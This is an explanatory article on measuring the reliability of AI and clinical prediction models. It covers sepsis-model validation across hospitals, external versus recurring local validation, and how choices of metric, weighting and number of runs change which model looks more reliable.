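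| Test site | AUC, local network | AUC, imported unchanged | AUC, imported and fine-tuned | Infections caught, unchanged | Infections caught, new threshold | Infections caught, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.902 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

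The networks trained elsewhere had almost as high an AUC as those trained locally. But at Portsmouth they missed 33 of every 100 infected patients, while their developers had aimed for 15. Setting a new threshold reduced this to 21, and fine-tuning reduced it to 20.

The two measures can give different results because AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. If every score at a new hospital is a little lower, the order stays the same but fewer patients cross the threshold. A paper that reports a stable AUC could therefore call these networks reliable across hospitals, while one that counts missed infections could call the same networks unreliable.

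Lowering a threshold to find more cases also tends to flag more uninfected patients. The method needs local cases too, which no hospital has at the start of an epidemic. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could start with an unmodified imported model and adjust it as patients arrive.

Even the "unchanged" networks used some local data, because the team rescaled each measurement using the average and spread at the new site. Rescaling removes the error when a laboratory's machine reads high for everybody, but it also hides part of the difference when a hospital's patients really are sicker. At Oxford, conditions also changed for the local network, which the team trained on patients from before the pandemic and from the first wave, then tested on patients from the second wave.

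Yang and colleagues call all the methods clinically effective because more than 95.9 percent of negative results were correct. Such a high percentage is easy to reach where infection is rare. In Birmingham's test set, 4.4 percent of patients were infected, so a model that labeled every patient negative would have been right 95.6 percent of the time. The Bedfordshire figures are the least certain because its test set contained only 29 infected patients, so each one changes the share of infections detected by more than three percentage points.

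### External tests or repeated local ones

External validation tests a model on data from a place or period that supplied none of its training data. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that no number of passes can prove a model is safe to use elsewhere, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Some researchers treat a pass as such proof.

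A model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Results varied so much between groups that the AUC in a new place could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths there could be anywhere from a quarter of what the model predicted to almost double.

Measurements also differ, including the answers that testers use to score a model. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52. The two pneumonia teams could therefore get different scores from the same model and images if they hired different radiologists.

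Van Calster and colleagues illustrate change over time with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died. Its AUC did not steadily decline, so doctors could still use it to rank patients by risk, but not to tell a patient their risk.

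Van Calster and colleagues still want more external tests. They recommend studies at many sites, then a local test before a hospital starts using a model, then monitoring. They object to journals requiring an external test in every paper about a new model, because a team can satisfy the rule by reporting results only from the one site where its model did well.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, would go further and replace external validation with "recurring local validation". They define reliability as stability across time, places and populations, both in how well a model ranks patients and in how well its predicted risks match actual outcomes. They doubt that one fixed model can be this stable when its inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. For example, they would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do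 equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

Under the proposal by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, a hospital first tests a model on its own past records. It then runs the model silently, recording the predictions without showing them to doctors, and fine-tunes it on the results. The hospital repeats the checks for as long as it uses the model. The shorter published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), cites Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a move in this direction.

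#### The case for keeping external tests

Some of the disagreement is about words. The Michigan study was both an external test of Epic's model and a local test for Michigan. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) describes external validation as a test on new, representative data from the population the model is meant for. This is close to what Youssef and colleagues call local validation.

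The main dispute is about tests at hospitals other than the buyer's, which let a buyer reject a poor model before spending months on it. A hospital also needs enough cases to run its own test. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month and sepsis in 4 percent of them would collect that many in two and a half to five months. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, it would take eight to seventeen years.

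If a hospital adjusts its model whenever performance falls, a steady score reflects both the model and its maintenance. Another hospital that installs the model and doesn't adjust it can't expect the same steady performance. The first hospital also has to test the tuned model on patients whose data it didn't use for tuning.

Other writers on clinical AI combine the two kinds of test. *From bedside to bench* treats external validation as essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed, but adds that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the test to the planned use. It calls for testing a model meant for one institution on later patients there and in a silent trial, and for also testing a model meant for wider use at other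 institutions.

The sepsis results support this combination. Researchers had to test the model at Michigan to learn that Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and at several hospitals to learn that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

#### What regulators ask for

In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, that still includes external validation. IMDRF asks manufacturers to check, before wide deployment, whether a model's performance "generalizes beyond the training environment". But its example is a test on data separate from the training data, and data from the first pneumonia team's held-out patients would qualify. IMDRF also recommends validation data that represent the people the device is meant for.

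IMDRF separately considers robustness to conditions "outside of the ideal use condition", such as noise, unusual values and deliberate attacks. A manufacturer that follows the draft would report a test at a second hospital as external validation and a test on blurred X-rays as a robustness test.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for suggestions on monitoring AI devices after release. The agency observed that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It accepted comments until December 1, 2025, and stressed that the request was not guidance. New FDA frameworks for evaluating real-world performance are among the agency's priorities for 2026 but "yet to come", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

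### Averages over miles and tasks

Monitoring usually produces an average that depends on the mix of conditions, as it does in an operational profile, so it can hide a rare danger. Suppose a company's driverless taxis had 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary roads. If one mile in 100,000 ran through a construction closure, and the taxis had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, the overall reduction would still be 79.9 percent.

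An average also leaves out events that nobody counts. If several taxis drove into a road closure but hit nothing, the number of injury crashes would stay the same. A regulator interested in closures therefore has to look at them separately and count wrong manoeuvres as well as injuries.

Users can also change an AI agent's average success rate by changing which tasks they give it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of monitoring tasks and 30 percent of coding tasks. If users give it equal numbers of each, its success rate is 55 percent. Once they learn what it does well and give it four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 70 percent, even though the agent is the same. Comparing its success on the same kinds of task before and after the mix changed would remove much of this effect.

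### Three reasons a score can change

A system's performance score can change in use because the inputs change, the people around the system behave differently, or the outcome is defined differently. All three could have contributed to the drop from Epic's figures to Michigan's, and comparing the two AUCs doesn't show which did. Later studies of the sepsis model come closer to separating these causes by holding some of them fixed.

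Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on the same patients and varied only the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 patient visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital system. Its AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under the definition used to train it, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. That nine-point range is almost as wide as the ten-point range between the four health systems that used a single definition.

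Which patients were counted mattered even more. By the definition used in training, the same model had an AUC of 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank most of these patients below someone who is seriously ill.

#### When doctors' actions become inputs

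Doctors' behaviour is harder to separate, because the model can learn from it. An order for a blood test suggests that a doctor already suspects something. When researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the first version did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The same model could therefore look better at a hospital where doctors act early, even if it gave them no useful warning.

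The second version depends less on such clues. Wong and colleagues found that scoring only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis lowered the AUC by one to three points. Using the definition the model was trained on, Dutta and colleagues found no drop for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC was only 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

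These differences also make published ranges hard to interpret. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version. The lowest and highest values match studies that Dutta and colleagues describe. The study with 0.47 scored only predictions made before treatment, and the one with 0.83 identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, so the range reflects differences in what the studies measured as well as differences between hospitals.

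#### When alerts change the outcome

An alert can also affect who counts as ill. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient may be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. A large effect is therefore unlikely, although doctors could have labelled somewhat different patients without changing the rate much.

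Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, but a silent trial cannot show what happens once doctors start responding to the model.

Effective responses to alerts can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of death, and the doctors it alerts prevent half of the deaths. Twenty patients die instead of 40, so the model seems to have doubled the true risk. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without treatment. A hospital could estimate it by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but it would have to justify putting those patients at risk. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions side by side without showing alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for their patients.

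## Comparing results that rest on different definitions

Two papers can both call a model reliable but support the claim with numbers that measure different things. Suppose two teams each test an AI agent on the same 100 office tasks, run every task many times, and then repeat the test with reworded instructions.

Model X always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. When the tasks are reworded, it solves 58. Model Y has a 90 percent chance of solving any of the 100 tasks on each attempt, and its average success rate falls to 72 percent with the new wording.

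| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | Y |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 | X |
| Success in all five runs | 0.60 | 0.59 | X, barely |
| Retention ratio | 0.97 | 0.80 | X |
| Accuracy under changed conditions | 58% | 72% | Y |

X is more reliable if reliability means outcome consistency or retained accuracy, but Y is more reliable if it means accuracy under changed conditions. The result for repeated runs depends on how many are counted. Y leads by 0.66 to 0.60 over four runs, and X leads by 0.60 to 0.35 over ten. At five runs they differ by 0.01, which is far too small a gap to rank them with only 100 tasks.

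### Which user needs which figure

A programmer who checks each answer and asks again if it is wrong should choose Y on accuracy. Y succeeds at least once in two attempts 99 percent of the time, while asking X again never helps with a task it can't do.

The choice is harder for a company whose agent works without review. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable when working on its own. They also consider an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60 percent of tasks easier to manage than one that succeeds on a random 60 percent. X has this advantage over Y but is much less accurate.

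The company can weigh the two by cost. Let h be the cost of having staff do a task, and e the cost of a mistake that nobody catches. If staff take over the 40 tasks that X can't do, then for every 100 tasks:

cost of X = 40h

cost of Y = 10e

X is cheaper when an uncaught mistake costs more than four times as much as doing the task by hand. With the new wording, Y makes 28 mistakes and X makes two, assuming the 58 tasks X solves are all among the original 60. X is then cheaper when an uncaught mistake costs more than about one and a half times as much as doing the task by hand. Both comparisons assume that the company can recognise beforehand which kinds of task X will fail.

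Success in all five runs matters to someone who needs the same report every working day and can't use a week with one missing. A buyer whose staff will word requests in their own way should look at accuracy under changed conditions. The retention ratio mainly helps a researcher who wants to know what share of its accuracy each model keeps after the rewording. A buyer should not choose by it alone, because it doesn't show how accurate the model was before the rewording.

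### Weak models that look stable

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of image-recognition research by Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes robustness as similar performance in training and testing, even when the two environments differ. They accept that a model that does very badly in both can count as robust. The definition is coherent, but a buyer who relied on it could end up with a model that performs consistently but too badly to be useful.

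A real model can be more consistent than another but less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) gave small models each medical question in five wordings and measured the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.85 to 0.89 on three sets of questions, and Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 0.77 to 0.81. But Gemma answered only 33 to 44 percent of questions correctly, compared with 49 to 65 percent for Llama. On 77 of 200 questions from one set, Gemma gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings.

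Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, deal with this problem by giving each model two scores. They study models that predict the paths of vehicles, using about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. Instead of splitting the scenes at random, they built three benchmarks, each of which withholds one kind of scene from training:

- scenes with many road users that don't affect the car, whom the researchers then remove
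- scenes with a high risk of conflict with other traffic
- scenes with unusual road layouts

For each measure of error, they compare a model with a reference:

score = √[(reference error / model error, familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error, withheld scenes)]

They average the scores over five measures and then over the three benchmarks. For the quality score, the reference is a naive model that knows only the car's own past path and has no map or information about other traffic. For the stability score, the reference is the same type of model trained and tested on a random split. A score above 1 means that the model did better than its reference. The averages are:

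| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model ranks last for quality but first for stability, because it had little accuracy to lose. On the random split, even the best of its six predicted end points missed the true one by an average of 10.7 metres, compared with 2.3 metres for Wayformer.

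The naive model's lead in stability is less solid than it looks in the table, because it comes entirely from the benchmark of unusual roads, where the model scored 1.19. On the other two benchmarks, it came second and fourth of the five models. The withheld roads mostly require driving straight ahead, which suits a model without a map. The naive model's errors were also about a quarter lower on that benchmark's familiar scenes than on the random split. The stability score therefore reflects both how easy a benchmark is and how well a model copes with the change.

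The choice of naive reference also affects how informative a comparison is. Navarro and colleagues point out that a rule such as "the car keeps its present speed" is easy to interpret but performs so badly that differences between real models become less informative. A trained reference model makes the comparison more interesting but is harder to interpret.

### Ratios, points and errors

On the benchmark with many irrelevant road users, the naive model's end-point error rose by 12 percent, or 1.39 metres, from 11.36 to 12.76 metres. Wayformer's rose by 21 percent, or 0.52 metres, from 2.43 to 2.94 metres. Of the five models, the naive model had the smallest percentage rise and the largest rise in metres. The percentage shows the change relative to a model's own starting error, but judging whether a gap is wide enough for a car requires the distance.

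Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose one model falls from 98 to 94 percent and another from 70 to 63. The more accurate model loses fewer points (4 against 7) and keeps a larger share of its accuracy (96 percent against 90). But its error rate triples, from 2 to 6 percent, while the other model's grows by less than a quarter. The tripling would matter most to a clinic whose staff have to correct every error. Wording can also be ambiguous. If accuracy starts at 60 percent, "accuracy fell by 10 percent" could mean a fall to 54 or to 50.

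The choice of measure doesn't always change the conclusion. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also calculated the relative drop in performance and the standard deviation of scores across versions of a question, and found trends similar to those for their main measure. They mostly compared easy tasks with hard ones, where the differences are large. Changing the measure is much more likely to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

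### Weights inside a single score

Combining several measures into one score doesn't settle which model is more reliable, because the ranking can depend on the weights someone chooses. Weighting accuracy, outcome consistency and retention ratio equally gives X a score of 0.86 and Y a score of 0.78. If accuracy gets more than about 47 percent of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally, Y scores higher.

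Three of the five equally weighted measures in the quality score for traffic models are distances. A fourth is how often a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path. Wayformer had the highest quality score, but its predicted paths came this close more often than the naive model's on all three benchmarks. AutoBot's did so least often, although it had the lowest stability score. A buyer concerned about collisions would want to see the 25-centimetre measure separately.

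Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately instead of including it in their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their purposes.

One quality can dominate a combined score even when all qualities have equal weight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranks image classifiers by several qualities combined, including resistance to deliberate attacks. When the attack was made harsher, the average resistance score fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The few models trained to resist attacks then stood many more standard deviations above the rest, so resistance dominated the overall ranking. Only attack-resistant models remained in the top five, even though the weights were unchanged.

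An average over many tasks also weights them implicitly. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to have the best model, examines ten leaderboards and finds that a model's lead can collapse when a few tasks are removed. A narrow lead built on small wins across most tasks can be more robust than a large lead that comes from a few tasks.

### Changes of unequal severity

Two retention ratios are comparable only if the conditions changed by a similar amount. A model that keeps 95 percent of its accuracy under slight blur may be less robust than one that keeps 85 percent under heavy blur. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists the severity of the change among the differences that make robustness results hard to compare, along with its type, the data, the measure and the level of performance that counts as acceptable.

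*Brittlebench* (2026) tested language models on altered prompts and found that the loss in performance depended on the type and number of alterations. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. That figure probably exaggerates the practical effect, because six models form 15 pairs and even one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a new ranking. Still, the result means that a ranking from one paper may not hold under another paper's alterations.

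The most direct way to compare two models is to run both under the same changed conditions. If that is impossible, a reference model that both papers tested can show roughly how severe each paper's conditions were. If an older model lost 5 points in one paper and 20 in the other, the second paper's conditions were probably harsher, at least for models of that kind. Readers can't correct the new models' results by subtracting this 15-point difference, because those models may have different weaknesses.

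### What a reader can convert

If a paper reports attempts and successes for each task under each condition, a reader can calculate every figure in the table for X and Y. The reader can also correct outcome consistency for a small number of runs, calculate success over any number of runs up to the number attempted, and reweight the results to match another user's mix of tasks.

A single average allows only a range. If a is the average success rate and the attempts are independent, then:

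aᵏ ≤ success in all k runs ≤ a

(2a − 1)² ≤ outcome consistency ≤ 1

The lower limits apply when every task is equally hard for the model, as for Y, and the upper limits apply when the model either always or never solves each task, as for X. With the new wording, we know only that Y averages 72 percent, so its chance of succeeding in all five runs could be anywhere from 19 to 72 percent. The range narrows as the average approaches 100 percent. For an average of 99 percent, it is 95 to 99 percent.

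A model's average score can stay steady between runs even when its answers to individual questions change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patients' records, with five runs in each of two modes on two benchmarks. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points between runs, but only 30 to 75 percent of questions, depending on the mode and benchmark, received the same set of answers in all five runs. Changes on individual questions largely cancelled out in the total.

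Two scores called "consistency" may also use different scales. A model that picks at random among four options each time would score about 0.50 on Hariprasad's measure, because some of its five answers agree by chance. If only one option is correct, the model's outcome consistency would be 0.25. Without the individual answers, a reader has no general way to convert one score into the other.

A retention ratio of 0.97 could describe a fall in accuracy from 60 to 58 percent or from 95 to 92 percent, so readers can calculate the two accuracies only if the paper reports one of them. Converting results from one kind of repetition to another, such as from repeated questions to retrained models, requires a new experiment.

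### What a paper should report

Like Freiesleben and Grote, Owotogbe and colleagues want a robustness claim to state its conditions and what counts as acceptable. They drew 43 requirements for checking such claims from 74 studies and sent 1,720 invitations to rate them, but only 128 researchers and practitioners responded. Respondents agreed in about 81 percent of the ratings. The survey measured whether the requirements seemed relevant, not whether they improve real audits.

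The requirements ask for the scope of the claim, the measure, the test conditions, the origin of the data and the limitations. None explicitly asks for the number of runs or a margin of error, which a reader needs in order to compare two results. A minimum report would combine both sets of information:

- What the researchers repeated, such as inputs or training runs. *Explainable deep learning techniques for microscopic fungi classification* infers "stable and reliable performance" from similar scores on five splits of one data set. The result covers new images from that data set and small changes to the training images, since any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their images.
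- What stayed fixed. For an agent, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings vary with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the software environment, the grader and the way researchers set test data aside. The computer system matters even for a model that reads images. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) defines a kind of inconsistency in which the same model gives different predictions for the same image on two systems.
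- How the test data relate to the training data. A paper should say whether they share a source, a period or individual patients, and admit it if nobody outside the developer knows.
- The number of runs, both for each input and for the training.
- The baseline scores. These are the model's accuracy before the change and, preferably, the accuracy of a simple model before and after it.
- The uncertainty, with an explanation of which kind of repetition it covers.

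With too few training runs, random variation can look like an improvement. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which software can prove that no small change will alter a model's answer. It surveys 11 papers on raising that share, none of which reported its uncertainty. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the standard deviation of the share across models trained with different random seeds was larger than the biggest improvement in any of the 11 papers. Navarro and colleagues trained each traffic model only once per benchmark, so some of the differences in their stability scores may also come from random variation between training runs.

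*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least ten seeds for each version of a method, and at least 30 if the effect is small. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods has a margin of error of about 0.9 points with ten runs of each, and about 0.5 points with 30. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. Running a large model 30 times may cost too much, but a paper can still state that its results come from a single run.

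### The list applied to an abstract

Konala and Koppu (2026), in *Explainable and reliable kidney CT image classification using self-supervised DeiT-Tiny transformer*, describe a model that sorts scans into normal kidneys, cysts, stones and tumours. In the abstract, they report 99.16 percent accuracy on a public data set and 97.03 percent on a separate one from Iraq. A reader who wants to know what "reliable" means in the title would find the following:

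| To report | In the abstract | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| What they repeated | A test on new images, then one on Iraqi data | Five-fold cross-validation on the training images |
| What stayed fixed | Not stated | One random split, with every image resized in the same way |
| Relation to the training data | Same public data set, then a separate one | 9,956 images for training and 2,490 for testing, with the same mix of diagnoses |
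| Number of runs | Not stated | Five folds in the cross-validation |
| Baseline | None | Scores of earlier models on the same public data set |
| Uncertainty | None | A statement that they calculated confidence intervals |

The abstract is better than many in that it includes a test on data from another source. The two accuracies give a retention ratio of 0.98, but the error rate on the second test is about three and a half times as high, at 2.97 percent compared with 0.84. The abstract doesn't give the number of Iraqi images, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the second score.

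The first score has a margin of error of about 0.4 points with 2,490 test images, if the images are independent. But a CT scan produces many similar slices of one body, and Konala and Koppu describe dividing the data by image and diagnosis. If slices from the same patient ended up in both training and testing, the model could do well partly by recognising patients.

The baseline changes how impressive the main result looks. Konala and Koppu list an earlier model that reached 100 percent on test images from the same public data set and another that reached 99.96 percent. They warn that scores above 99 percent may not carry over to real use because of bias in the data. The lower Iraqi result is therefore the more informative of the two.

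They could state, in about the same space, that the model correctly classified 99.16 percent of 2,490 held-out images from one public data set and 97.03 percent of the images from Iraq. They would also need to give the number of Iraqi images, a margin of error for each percentage, and the number of training runs. A hospital could then compare the model with others tested on the same images. It would still need to test the model on images from its own scanner, and to learn from the paper whether any patient's images appeared in both training and testing.
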